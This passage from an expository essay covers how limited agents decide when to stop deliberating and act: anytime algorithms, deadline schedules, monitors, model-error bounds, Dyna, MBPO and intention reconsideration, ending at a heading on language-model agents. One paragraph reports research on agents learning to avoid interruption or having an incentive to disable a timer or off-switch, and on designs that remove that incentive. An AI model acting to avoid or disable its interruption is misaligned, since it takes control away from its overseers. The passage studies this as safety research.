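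(2^(k+2) − 1) / 2^k = 4 − 1/2^k,

which is always less than 4. So an agent that doesn't know its deadline needs at most four times as long to get the result it could have had by knowing the deadline from the start. Before the first run finishes, it has only its default action.

Doubling is the best fixed multiple. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches r²/(r − 1), which is 4 for r = 2 and 4.5 for both r = 1.5 and r = 3. The agent spends too long on runs that it soon replaces if r is small, and may lose a very long run to an interruption if r is large. According to Bernstein and colleagues, *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) shows that no sequence of run lengths, whether or not it uses a fixed multiple, does better than 4 on a single processor.

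Several processors working in parallel reduce the ratio. Bernstein and colleagues give each processor a run in turn and make each run (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the last, where m is the number of processors. They prove that the worst ratio is then

(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m,

and that no other schedule does better. This comes to about 2.6 for two processors, 2.1 for three and 1.4 for ten.

Cutting the time for deliberation to a quarter may lower the quality of the answer only a little. In the coin example, a prediction is worth 0.483 on average, before costs, after 28 simulated tosses and 0.444 after 7. A chess program whose search time doubles with each extra move of depth would search two moves less deeply if given a quarter of the time.

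The factor of four applies when the agent knows nothing about the deadline. If the rover knows that the storm will arrive between 28 and 40 seconds from now, it should plan a single 28-second run. With doubling, it would have the result of an 8-second run at second 28, and of a 16-second run from second 31. Zilberstein and colleagues also show how to choose the best sequence of runs when the agent knows only the probabilities of different deadlines.

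The proof also assumes that every run finishes on time and starts from scratch. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the running time of some searches is hard to predict. Other algorithms can reuse work from earlier runs, so converting them would take less extra time than the ratio implies.

### Checking progress

Unless an outside event such as a storm interrupts an anytime algorithm, there must be some way to determine when it stops. A designer can set the running time in advance from the performance profile. Alternatively, a separate program, called a monitor, can check the stored answer from time to time and stop the planner when further planning no longer looks worthwhile. The monitor uses the kind of stopping rule described earlier, but applies it from outside the planner.

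Monitoring helps when progress is hard to predict. Suppose the rover incurs a penalty of 1 for each kilometre it drives and 0.1 for each second it plans. For the five rocks, the total penalty is 15 with no planning, 9.1 if planning stops after second 1, 8.4 after second 4, and 6.7 after second 17. But planning yields no improvement during the eight seconds between seconds 4 and 13. A monitor that predicts only one second ahead therefore stops long before second 17, even if its predictions are perfect.

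Hansen and Zilberstein mention a real program of this kind, by Horvitz and Jack Breese, in which the expected improvement was flat at first and substantial later. Their own monitor takes all the remaining time steps into account. They calculate in advance whether to stop or continue for every combination of running time and quality, so the monitor only has to look up the answer. The calculation takes a number of steps proportional to m²n, where m is the number of quality levels and n is the number of time steps, or about 40,000 for 20 levels and 100 time steps.

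Svegliato and colleagues' monitor predicts the rest of a run by fitting a curve to the quality of the answers so far and extending it, so it needs no performance profile. They compared it with Hansen and Zilberstein's monitors on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, using tours of 50 to 90 cities. They measured how far the results, after a penalty for time spent, fell short of the best possible.

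| Monitor | Prediction from the current run | Prediction from a performance profile |
|---|---|---|
| Looks all the way ahead | 1.1% to 1.6% | 1.8% to 3.7% |
| Looks one step ahead | 14% to 37% | 34% to 57% |

Predicting from the current run was better in every case, but looking further ahead made a much larger difference. The fitted curve assumes steadily diminishing returns, so it smooths over short stretches without progress. It might do worse on a problem where the largest improvement comes after a long stretch without progress.

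Checking can itself take time. To find out how good a plan is, the rover may have to simulate the whole drive. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore have the monitor make two decisions at each check: how much longer to run the planner, and whether to check again at the end of that time or simply stop and act. If V(q, t) is the expected value with an answer of quality q at time t, and a check costs C, then V(q, t) is the larger of

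```
run for Δt, then act:     average of U(q′, t + Δt)
run for Δt, then check:   average of V(q′, t + Δt) − C
```

for the best choice of Δt. Here U is the utility of acting on an answer, with the cost of time taken off, and the averages are over the possible new qualities q′.

Suppose the rover's planner is looking for a shortcut that would add 10 to the rover's utility. Each minute of planning subtracts 1 and, if the planner hasn't found the shortcut yet, has a 1/2 chance of finding it. The planner stores the shortcut once it finds it, so the rover will use it even if the monitor never checks. Checking only lets the monitor stop the planning once the shortcut has been found.

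| Cost of a check | Check every minute | Check every two minutes | Plan for three minutes, no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 7.33 | 5.75 |
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 6.67 | 5.75 |
| 1.1 | 5.80 | 5.87 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.75 |

The monitor should check every minute when the penalty for each check is small, every two minutes when it is 1.1, and never when it is 2. The earlier paper *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* also takes into account how well the monitor can estimate the quality of the current answer.

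A monitor can also fail to stop, like the host who always expects his next detail to help. If there is no shortcut, then even after a thousand failed checks this monitor assigns a probability of 1/2 to finding one in the next minute. Hansen and Zilberstein's method assumes that future progress depends only on the quality of the current answer, so a long run without progress doesn't lower this estimate. Their planner does eventually stop, because they also give it a maximum running time.

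### Interruption as an unknown penalty

Ortega and colleagues base their theory of limited agents on interruption. Their agent avoids the regress by never trying to account for the cost of its own thinking. It tries to maximize its utility U until it unexpectedly runs out of time or memory, and then has to commit to whatever policy it has reached. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have deliberately maximized U − C, where C is some cost of thinking.

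They model this as a game in which the agent doesn't know its exact objective:

1. There is a set of possible penalties C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, each standing for a different interruption.
2. Nature secretly chooses one of them.
3. The agent solves U − C₁, then U − C₂, and so on, starting with the solutions that take the least effort.
4. When it solves the problem with the penalty that nature chose, the computation stops and the agent acts on that solution.

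The agent never has to work out which penalty applies, so it needs no higher level of reasoning for that. In effect, it is an anytime algorithm with an answer ready for each possible interruption.

To turn this into a formula, Ortega and colleagues need to measure how much effort a decision takes. They picture thinking as drawing options at random until one falls in a target set. If a fraction p of the options are in the set, this takes 1/p draws on average. They require the measure to depend continuously on p, to be larger for smaller targets, and to equal the sum of the efforts of each stage when the agent narrows its options in stages. Only a multiple of the logarithm of 1/p meets these requirements. Finding one option in 64 therefore counts as twice the effort of finding one in 8.

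Let Q(x) be the probability that the agent would choose option x without thinking, and P(x) the probability after thinking. The agent then maximizes

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The first term is expected utility. The second is a penalty for moving away from Q, and α sets how much thinking the agent can afford. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(x) to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives the solution

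P(x) = Q(x) e^(αU(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the agent chooses at random, with a preference for better options that grows with α. At α = 0 it follows Q, which serves as its default action. As α grows without limit, it becomes certain to choose the best option that Q allows.

For the party host, indoors is worth 0.61 and outdoors 0.60. The table compares his choice with one in which the better option is worth 0.50 more. In both cases, the two options are equally likely before any thinking.

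| α | Chance of choosing the better option, ahead by 0.01 | Chance of choosing the better option, ahead by 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.731 | more than 0.999 |
| 1,000 | more than 0.999 | more than 0.999 |

At α = 10, the agent nearly always gets the important choice right and makes the unimportant one almost at random. This is a sensible way to deal with Fredkin's paradox, and the agent doesn't have to recognize which choice is important.

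However, the theory assumes that the interruption will come. If the list of penalties is infinite and nature never stops the computation, the agent keeps solving problems and never acts. If a designer can choose α, the designer has to decide how much thinking is worthwhile instead of the agent. The logarithm is also a doubtful measure when time is the limiting resource. An agent that draws one option at a time needs eight times as long to find one in 64 as one in 8, although the logarithm only doubles.

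### When more thought gives a worse action

A performance profile usually rises with time. Bernstein and colleagues assume that it never falls, for any algorithm on any problem. The assumption is safe for the five rocks, because the planner can measure each route exactly and keeps the shortest, but it is less safe when the agent has to judge its plans by an incomplete model.

Suppose the party host has overlooked two things. An outdoor party is still worth something in drizzle, which raises its expected utility from 0.60 to 0.62, and mosquitoes lower it by 0.03. The true expected utilities are therefore 0.59 for outdoors and 0.61 for indoors, so his original model correctly favours indoors. If the timer goes off after he thinks of the drizzle but before he thinks of the mosquitoes, he holds the party outdoors and loses 0.02. His more complete model leads to a worse action because the two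 omissions had nearly cancelled out. Storing the best plan doesn't protect him, because his model at that moment ranks outdoors higher.

Even an accurate simulator can mislead the agent in a particular case. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If the first simulated toss lands heads and the next two land tails, the agent switches from the right prediction to the wrong one. Good's theorem guarantees only that more tosses never make the prediction worse *on average*.

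The same may have happened in *Dynamic Thinker*, where a small penalty for searching led to shorter searches and a higher score on one knapsack task. But the agents with and without the penalty were trained separately, so the longer search may not have caused the lower score.

The host could switch only when a new plan beats his current one by at least 0.03. That would have kept him indoors, but it would also make him ignore real improvements smaller than 0.03.

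### Choosing the deadline

A timer set without knowledge of the problem may go off too early or too late. Suppose the planner runs until the timer goes off. For the five rocks, with the same costs as before, a 3-second timer then leads to a total cost of 9.3 and a 60-second timer to 11. The best total is 6.7, at 17 seconds, but the designer could hardly have known that. Both timers still do better than the default route, which costs 15. The doubling schedule doesn't help here, because it makes good use of the time the agent gets but doesn't affect how much it gets.

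A timer works better as a backup to the agent's own stopping rule. With the exact rule for the coin, when each toss lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01, the agent never makes more than 29 tosses, so a timer set to 30 would never interrupt it. If a faulty rule let the agent toss forever, the timer would limit its loss to 0.30. In the problem from Hay and colleagues where the best policy has no fixed limit, a limit of 20 trials would cut short only about 3 deliberations in 10,000. The designer needs only a rough idea of how long sensible deliberation takes, because the timer rarely goes off unless something is wrong.

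The deadline can also come from the world. A rover with a wind sensor can plan for as long as the air is calm and set off when the wind rises. This works only if the sensor gives enough warning for the drive. (An unexpected observation can have the opposite effect too, and send a moving agent back to planning.)

### Buridan's ass and the timer

In a story associated with the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass stands exactly halfway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues in *Buridan's Principle* (2012) that the difficulty is physical, and that no device can guarantee a discrete choice, such as left or right, from a continuous input within a fixed time.

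The argument assumes only that a tiny change in the ass's starting point leads to no more than a tiny change in its position after any given time, such as an hour. One pile is at 0, the other is at 1, and the ass starts at some point x from 0 to 1. If it starts at either pile, it stays there and eats. Its position after an hour therefore varies continuously from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so for some starting points the ass is still between the piles when the hour is up. A rule such as "if undecided, go left" doesn't help, because the ass must then decide whether it is undecided, which is another discrete choice from a continuous input.

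A timer faces this problem when its signal reaches the planner's computer, which has to register the signal as arriving before or after a given tick of its clock. If the signal arrives almost exactly on the tick, the circuit that registers it can hover between the two answers, and there is no fixed time by which it is certain to settle.

In practice, engineers make the computer wait briefly before it uses the answer, because the chance that the circuit still hasn't settled falls exponentially with time. If that chance halves every tenth of a nanosecond, then after ten nanoseconds it is 1 in 2^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. A rover that had received one such signal every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have had a failure. The rover works equally well whether the signal counts as arriving before or after the tick, as long as the circuit settles on one.

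Lamport's principle therefore rules out a perfect guarantee but gives no reason to expect endless deliberation. Once the rover has digitized its measurements, it can compare two plans in a fixed number of steps and break an exact tie with a rule such as "keep the stored plan".

### Avoiding the interruption

An agent that expects to gain by thinking longer may have a reason to disable the timer. If a timer makes the owner of the ever-better wine drink it at step 10, he gets 0.9, but he could get 0.99 by removing the timer and waiting until step 100. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong study how learning agents might come to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in, so the robot may learn to stay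 indoors. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the policy it eventually learns for a world without them. They show that Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property and that another method, Sarsa, has it after a small change. The main objection is that although such an agent hasn't learned to avoid the switch, it has no reason to keep it working, and an agent that plans ahead could foresee an interruption it has never experienced. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose instead an agent that is unsure how much people value what it is about to do. If a person who knows better decides whether to switch it off, that decision gives the agent free information, so by the same reasoning as in Good's theorem it expects to do at least as well by leaving the switch alone. This incentive disappears if the agent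 becomes certain of its utility, and weakens if it thinks the person makes mistakes. A simple timer doesn't create the same incentive, because it goes off whatever the agent is about to do and so gives it no information, unless whoever set the timer knew something about how long the problem deserved.

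## Correcting the model with observations from the world

A timer can make the rover set off, but its plan still depends on its model. The simulated coin landed heads exactly as often as the real one, so more tosses could only help on average. But when a simulator is wrong, more computation finds a better plan for the simulated world, which may be a poor plan for the real one.

### What thought cannot supply

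Suppose the rover can go left or right around a ridge. One way leads to shelter, which is worth 1, and the other leads to a dead end, which is worth −1. The simulator favours left however often the rover runs it, because every run uses the same map. The rover knows from past trips that the simulator is right in 70% of such cases. With unlimited free simulation, it goes left and expects

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

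The rover could instead drive a short way to the left, see whether the route is open, and come back if it isn't. If this test reduces the payoff by k and always gives the right answer, the expected payoff is 1 − k. The test is better than any amount of simulation when k is below 0.6.

A less reliable test is worth less. If it is right 90% of the time, the rover does best to follow it, for an expected value of 0.8 − k, so the test is worthwhile only when k is below 0.4. A single test that is right 70% of the time or less adds nothing, because no result would justify overruling the simulator.

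More simulators could help, but only if they made different mistakes. A majority vote of three simulators, each right 70% of the time with independent errors, would be right 78% of the time, which would raise the expectation to 0.57. To get independent errors, someone would probably have to survey the ridge three times.

If the rover has to pass the same ridge ten times, it can learn by acting instead of running the test. A rover that relies only on its simulator has an expected total of 10 × 0.4 = 4. One that goes left the first time and uses the result to choose its later routes has an expected total of 0.4 + 9 = 9.4, provided it can get back out of the dead end.

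More thought can also make the action worse. Suppose the real coin lands heads 40% of the time, but the simulated coin lands heads 60% of the time. The agent tosses the simulated coin, then predicts that the real coin will land on whichever side came up more often. As before, it gains 1 for a right prediction and loses 1 for a wrong one.

| Simulated tosses | Chance that the agent predicts heads | Expected worth of the real prediction |
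|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.600 | −0.040 |
| 3 | 0.648 | −0.059 |
| 9 | 0.733 | −0.093 |
| 29 | 0.864 | −0.146 |
| No limit | 1 | −0.200 |

An agent that tosses for long enough expects to gain 0.2 by predicting heads, and on average it loses 0.2.

Model expansion alone doesn't solve this. The agent might hypothesize that its simulator is biased, but it would learn the direction of the bias by watching the real coin, not by reflecting.

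The agent also cannot expect to finish correcting its model, because it is too small to hold a complete one. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that keep adapting to make the best use of their limited capacity and never settle on a final solution.

### How errors grow with the planning horizon

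A small error in the model can become a large error in the plan if the agent looks far ahead. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it under these assumptions:

- The model and the world have the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action.
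- The reward at each step is between 0 and 1.
- The model's expected reward is never wrong by more than ε_R.
- The model's probabilities for the next state are never wrong by more than ε_T, adding up the errors over all possible next states.

If V is the true value of following some policy and V̂ is its value according to the model, then from any starting state

```
|V − V̂|  ≤  ε_R / (1 − γ)  +  γ ε_T / (2 (1 − γ)²)
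```

1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, and is also the largest value any policy can have. An error in the rewards can count once at each of those steps. An error in the probabilities can put the agent in the wrong state and make its predictions wrong for all the steps that follow, which is why the second term contains the square.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Multiplier for ε_R | Multiplier for ε_T |
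|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 4,950 |

Suppose ε_T is 0.02, which means the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step. At γ = 0.9, its estimate of a policy's value can be off by at most 0.9 out of 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of 100, which rules out almost no errors.

The bound is looser than it needs to be, because the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1% at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and actual probabilities still overlap. If they lose at most 1% of their overlap per step, at least 90% remains after 10 steps and 37% after 100. This leads to a bound of

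```
1 / (1 − γ)  −  (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))
```

With ε_T = 0.02 and no error in the rewards, it comes to 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99.

Lobel and Parr also show by example that no smaller bound is possible. To apply their example to the rover, suppose it is parked in permanent sunshine and gains 1 at every step. Its model wrongly includes a 1% chance at each step of falling into permanent shade, where it would gain nothing. At γ = 0.99, the true value of staying put is 100, but its value under the model is 50.3.

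An agent chooses its plan by comparing values in the model, so it may overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one. Its loss can therefore be up to twice the bound, or 99.5 out of 100 in the rover's case. These are worst cases, and in practice many errors are harmless or cancel out.

Neither bound depends on how much the agent computes. Even if the rover works out the exact value of every policy in its model, the gap between model and world stays the same. An agent can tighten the bounds by making its model more accurate or by caring less about the distant future. As in the example of the ever-better wine, agents that care a lot about the future also wait longest to act.

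The first, third and fourth assumptions in the list are hard to meet for an agent still expanding its model. The error limits must hold in every state, including ones the agent has never seen. If the party host has left out a variable, such as whether he has a porch, his model doesn't have the same states as the world, so the lemma doesn't directly apply.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version that uses the model's error on the data the agent has collected, instead of its largest error anywhere. This version adds a term for how far the evaluated policy departs from the one that collected the data. An agent can therefore trust its model more when it plans to act much as it has before.

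### The loop of acting and correcting

Instead of trying to perfect the model first, an agent can correct it as it goes:

```
repeat:
    prediction  ← what the model gives for the plan's next action
    carry out that action
    observation ← what the sensors report
    if the observation fits the prediction:
        adjust the probabilities in the model
    else:
        expand the model to explain the observation
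    if the change to the model could affect the plan:
        replan
```

Suppose the rover's model includes two kinds of sand. The wheels slip on 10% of steps on firm sand and on 50% of steps on soft sand. The rover initially assigns an 80% probability to the sand ahead being firm. After it takes one step and slips, firm sand has a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and soft sand 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the probability of soft sand rises from 20% to 56%. A second slip raises it to 86%. So far the rover has only adjusted probabilities, but it may already have reason to plan a route around the sand.

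If the rover slips on all of its first ten steps, its model makes soft sand practically certain. But even on soft sand, ten slips in a row would happen only about once in a thousand times. The rover would miss this if it only compared its two hypotheses with each other, because soft sand still fits far better than firm sand. It also has to compare the observations with what its best hypothesis predicts.

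The mismatch also suggests where to expand the model. The rover could think about storms, rocks or the batteries, but none of these would explain the slipping, whereas a broken wheel might. If a broken wheel would make the rover slip on 95% of steps, and the rover gives a broken wheel a prior probability of 1%, the ten slips raise that probability to 97%.

There is a risk in testing a new hypothesis on the same observations that suggested it, since an agent can nearly always invent something that fits. Ice would explain the ten slips about as well as a broken wheel. The rover can tell them apart by driving with its other wheels, which would slip on ice too. (A language-model agent gets a similar kind of correction when it runs a program it has written and reads the error message.)

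An agent can ignore some prediction errors. If the rocks turn out to be redder than the model predicted, the rover can usually ignore the difference, because a better model of their colour wouldn't change the route. The value of computation also applies here, so expanding the model is worthwhile when it might change the action enough to justify the effort.

An agent can also use prediction errors to decide when to stop thinking and when to start again. While the wheels behave as predicted, the rover has little reason to refine its model of the sand and can keep driving. A surprise is a reason to stop and think, but the rover needs a threshold for what counts as a surprise. If it replans whenever an observation falls in the least likely 5% under its model, it will replan on about five of every hundred steps even if the model is perfect. With a stricter threshold, it has fewer false alarms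 but takes longer to detect a real mistake.

Replanning after each step also keeps some errors from building up. Suppose the rover drifts 10 cm to the left for every metre it drives, and its model omits this drift. On a straight 100-metre drive, it ends up 10 metres off course if it never checks its position, but stays within about 10 cm of its route if it measures its position and corrects its heading after each metre. After a few metres it can also detect that the errors all point the same way and add the drift to its model. Frequent replanning helps less with consequences far in the future. The rover still needs a long-range prediction to choose between the north and south shelters, and it may be most of the way there before it observes any sign that it chose wrong.

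### Dyna

An early design that combines acting, learning a model and planning with it is Dyna, by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the program learns in the same way from real and simulated experience. On each pass it

1. decides whether the next experience will be real or simulated;
2. takes the current state if the experience is real, or picks any state if it is simulated;
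3. chooses an action, and gets the next state and reward from the world or from the model;
4. updates the model, if the experience was real; and
5. updates its estimates of which states and actions are good.

The program plans through many small updates, most of which look only one action ahead, so it can interrupt and resume planning at any time.

Sutton tested Dyna in a maze of 6 by 9 squares. The program started with no information about the maze. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing elsewhere, then returned to the start. Sutton compared versions with 0, 10 and 100 simulated experiences for each real one. With 100, the program had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without simulation, each trip added only about one step to the route it had learned. Halfway through the second trip, it had learned only the last step before the goal, while the version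 with 100 simulated experiences had found good moves for much of the maze.

The next two experiments changed the maze partway through, which made a previously correct model wrong. In both, the programs had 10 simulated experiences for each real one. In the first, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The original version of Dyna got almost no further reward. Two versions based on Q-learning reliably found the new path after about 800 steps.

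In the second experiment, only a long path was open for the first 3,000 steps, and then Sutton opened a shortcut without closing the long path. The only version of the program that found the shortcut gave each action a bonus proportional to √n, where n is the number of steps since the program last tried that action in the real maze. As n grew, the program became more likely to try the action again.

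When Sutton blocked the path, the programs ran into a barrier where their models had predicted an open square. When he opened the shortcut, the long path still worked as predicted, so a program that kept to it never saw evidence that its model was wrong.

### Short simulated runs from real states

Since a model's errors grow with the length of a prediction, an agent can limit them by simulating only a few steps at a time, starting from states it has actually visited. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduces a learning method based on this idea, called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). The agent acts, records what happens, and trains a model on the record. It then picks states from the record, simulates a few steps from each, and uses the results to improve its policy. The model is a group of neural networks, and each prediction comes from one of them chosen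 at random, so the agent is less likely to settle on a policy that works only because of one network's mistakes.

Janner and colleagues first derived a limit on how far the simulated results could mislead the agent, which was lowest with no simulation. But they had assumed that the model's error would grow at a fixed, pessimistic rate as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. When they measured the error, it did grow as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

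With the measured error in place of the pessimistic one, some simulation can be worthwhile. Let ε_π be how much the policy has changed since the agent collected its data, and ε_m the model's error under the new policy. Both are differences between probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The revised limit on the error is then proportional to

γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m

for simulated runs of k steps. Adding another step lowers this figure as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m. At γ = 0.9 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 16 steps if the model's error is 0.02, and 7 steps if it is 0.05. If the error is 0.1 or more, the agent shouldn't simulate at all.

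Janner and colleagues report that MBPO learned substantially faster than other recent model-based methods and eventually did as well as the best model-free ones. The approach is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes versions that use roughly 5 to 20 simulated steps for every real one in their updates, but still need the real data to limit the effect of the model's errors.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) compared MBPO with Soft Actor-Critic, which is MBPO without the simulated data. MBPO did better on six simulated robot tasks from OpenAI Gym, even when its simulated runs lasted a single step. They then tested MBPO on fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine and has some similar tasks. On six of the fifteen, MBPO never did better than an agent acting at random,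 while Soft Actor-Critic learned all six.

Part of the reason may be that the model was too inaccurate to predict even one step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured its error as a percentage of the size of the correct answer. The error settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks, above 25% on the six failed tasks, and above 100% on those with a hopping robot. They tried several recent remedies, and none worked consistently. A different method that used simulated data failed on the same six tasks. But they point out that DreamerV3, which also learns in simulation, does very well on the DeepMind tasks, so the results aren't evidence against learned models in general.

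An agent could also simulate more in some situations than in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the simulated runs accordingly. This should help where the model's uncertainty reflects a lack of data. It may help less with a misspecified model, which can be wrong even where its estimated uncertainty is low, as with the agent that had watched a biased simulator for too long.

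### How often to reconsider

Replanning after every step takes time, and an agent that keeps switching plans in a changing world may never finish anything. Rao and Georgeff describe the need to balance reassessing options against staying committed to a plan.

A simple calculation gives a first idea of how often to replan. Suppose replanning costs c, the world changes with a small probability p at each step, and after a change each step of the old plan wastes w. If the agent replans every n steps, its average cost per step is about

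c/n + pwn/2,

which is lowest at n = √(2c/(pw)). If c and w are both 1 and the world changes on 2% of steps, the agent should replan every 10 steps. If the world changes four times as fast, it should replan every 5. But the formula assumes that a new plan is ready immediately and usually stays good until the next one, and both assumptions fail when the world changes very quickly.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering it, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They tested the agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent moves tiles into holes while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear. They found that performance depended on how fast the world changed as well as on how often the agent reconsidered, and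 that committing to a plan could be effective.

Martha Pollack repeated and extended the work in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to keep itself fueled and scored more when a tile's shape matched the hole. Her *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports results for 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The agents ranged from one that stopped to consider every change it noticed to one that seldom reconsidered before completing its plan.

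More committed agents tended to score higher. As the world changed faster, the most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one grew, peaked, and then shrank, though it never became negative. The difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates of change. Beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no benefit.

Pollack attributes the rise and fall to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options come up and there is usually time to think about them, so ignoring them saves little. As changes become more frequent, the committed agent saves more thinking but misses more opportunities. Each missed opportunity also matters more, because the agent can take only a small share of them. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

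These results suggest that an agent shouldn't go back to planning every time it notices a change. How far they apply outside Tileworld is less clear, because the right balance between planning and acting depends on how long planning takes and how much a missed opportunity is worth. Even the most committed agent reconsidered occasionally. An agent that never reconsidered would keep driving towards a shelter that the storm had already destroyed.

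Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide after each observation whether to reconsider its intentions, using Russell and Wefald's comparison of thinking with acting. In Tileworld this agent did better than agents that reconsidered at a fixed rate. But it had to know in advance how likely different changes were, and those probabilities had to stay the same. An agent with a wrong model of how the world changes might check that model at the wrong times.

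### Actions that cannot be undone

The test at the ridge was better than simulation partly because the rover could come back. Suppose that if the left route is a dead end, there is a probability q that the rover gets stuck there while looking, and receives −1. Its expected result is then

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 2q) − k = 1 − 0.6q − k.

The test is better than relying on the simulator when k is below 0.6 × (1 − q). If the rover has an even chance of getting stuck, the test is worthwhile only if the rover gives up less than 0.3 for it. If the rover is certain to get stuck, testing the left route is the same as choosing it, so giving up anything for the test is worse than relying on the simulator.

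More thought can be worthwhile before an action of this kind, because the agent won't be able to use what it learns from taking it. If a fall would destroy the rover, the rover can learn about the edge of a cliff from a photograph or simulated drives instead. It can also start with the smallest action that would reveal a mistake, such as putting one wheel on the sand.

But the rover has to use its model to decide which actions it can undo, and the model may be wrong about this too. A slope that looks easy to climb back up may turn out to be loose gravel. Refusing every action that might be permanent doesn't solve the problem, because waiting can't be undone either once the storm arrives.

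### Places the agent never goes

An agent observes only the results of what it does, so its model can stay wrong about actions it doesn't take. Suppose the rover's model values the northern route at −1 and the southern route at 0.2. The southern estimate is correct, but the northern route is actually worth 1. The rover always goes south, sees its prediction confirmed, and never discovers that it could have gained five times as much.

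Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar trap for agents that reason about their own choices. If such an agent wrongly concludes that an action would turn out badly, it doesn't take the action, so it may never get the feedback that would correct the mistake.

The remedy is to try actions that currently look worse, as the version of Dyna with the bonus did. Sutton found that before the shortcut opened, this version received slightly less reward than it could have, because it kept checking actions that were no good. In a maze that never changed, it would eventually do worse than the version without the bonus. Sutton suggests that the program could learn how large the bonus should be from how much the world varies.

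### Gathering data for ever

An agent can also fail to stop exploring. Sutton's bonus grows without limit for any action the program leaves untried, so the program keeps returning to every action. It still reaches the goal because the goal carries a reward, but an agent that valued only new information might never try to reach it.

Unpredictable noise can trap such an agent. Suppose the rover earns a reward for surprise, measured as −log₂ p, where p is the probability its model gave to what it then observed. A rock that never moves soon earns it almost nothing. A fair coin never becomes easier to predict, so it keeps earning the rover 1 bit per toss, and the rover would do best to stay and watch it.

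In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) proposes rewarding improvement in prediction instead, an idea that goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The reward is how much better the updated model predicts recent observations than the old model did. Once the rover has learned that the coin is fair, the old and new models predict it equally badly, so another toss earns no reward. Csaky also subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and storing information, which would give the rover a reason to leave. The paper doesn't report a test of this proposal.

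Rewarding improvement deals with pure noise, but the agent may not be able to tell noise from a pattern that takes a long time to learn. It will miss some patterns if it gives up whenever progress stalls for a while, but if it never gives up, it will keep trying to predict the coin. And in a world much larger than the agent, there may always be something else to learn to predict.

Noise can also keep an agent planning. A rover that replans after every surprise could spend a windy day replanning. Similarly, the wind in *DynamicNOP-1* kept carrying Lin's agent to places where it had to think again.

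### Observations do not make the agent commit

Good's theorem applies to real observations as well as simulated ones, so a rover that faces no penalty for taking photographs may keep taking them until the storm arrives. In the coin example, the agent could watch real tosses before making its prediction, with the same penalty of 0.01 per toss. The calculations would be the same. Real tosses would protect the agent from a biased simulator, but it could still watch too many of them, so it would need the same rule for when to predict.

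An agent that alternates between acting and correcting its model can still deliberate endlessly when it replans. After driving its first metre, the rover can spend forever working out what follows from its new observation and improved model. Dyna avoids this in Sutton's experiments only because he fixed the number of simulated experiences for each real one. When that number is 100, the program has to take another real step after every hundred simulated ones, whether or not its plan is any good.

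## Experiments on language-model agents

Unlike Dyna, an agent built on a language model usually has no fixed ratio of thinking to acting. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a surrounding program looks in that text for tool calls, such as an instruction to edit a file or run a test. The program carries out each call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In the loop from the first section, another sentence of reasoning is "think" and a tool call is "act". How often the model does each depends mostly on its training.

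A language-model agent can't think forever, because its context window limits how much text it can read and write during a task. Developers usually also limit how many tokens or how much money it can use. Experiments therefore look for milder failures, such as an agent that plans when it should run a test, or a model that keeps reasoning after someone tells it to stop.

### Overthinking on software tasks

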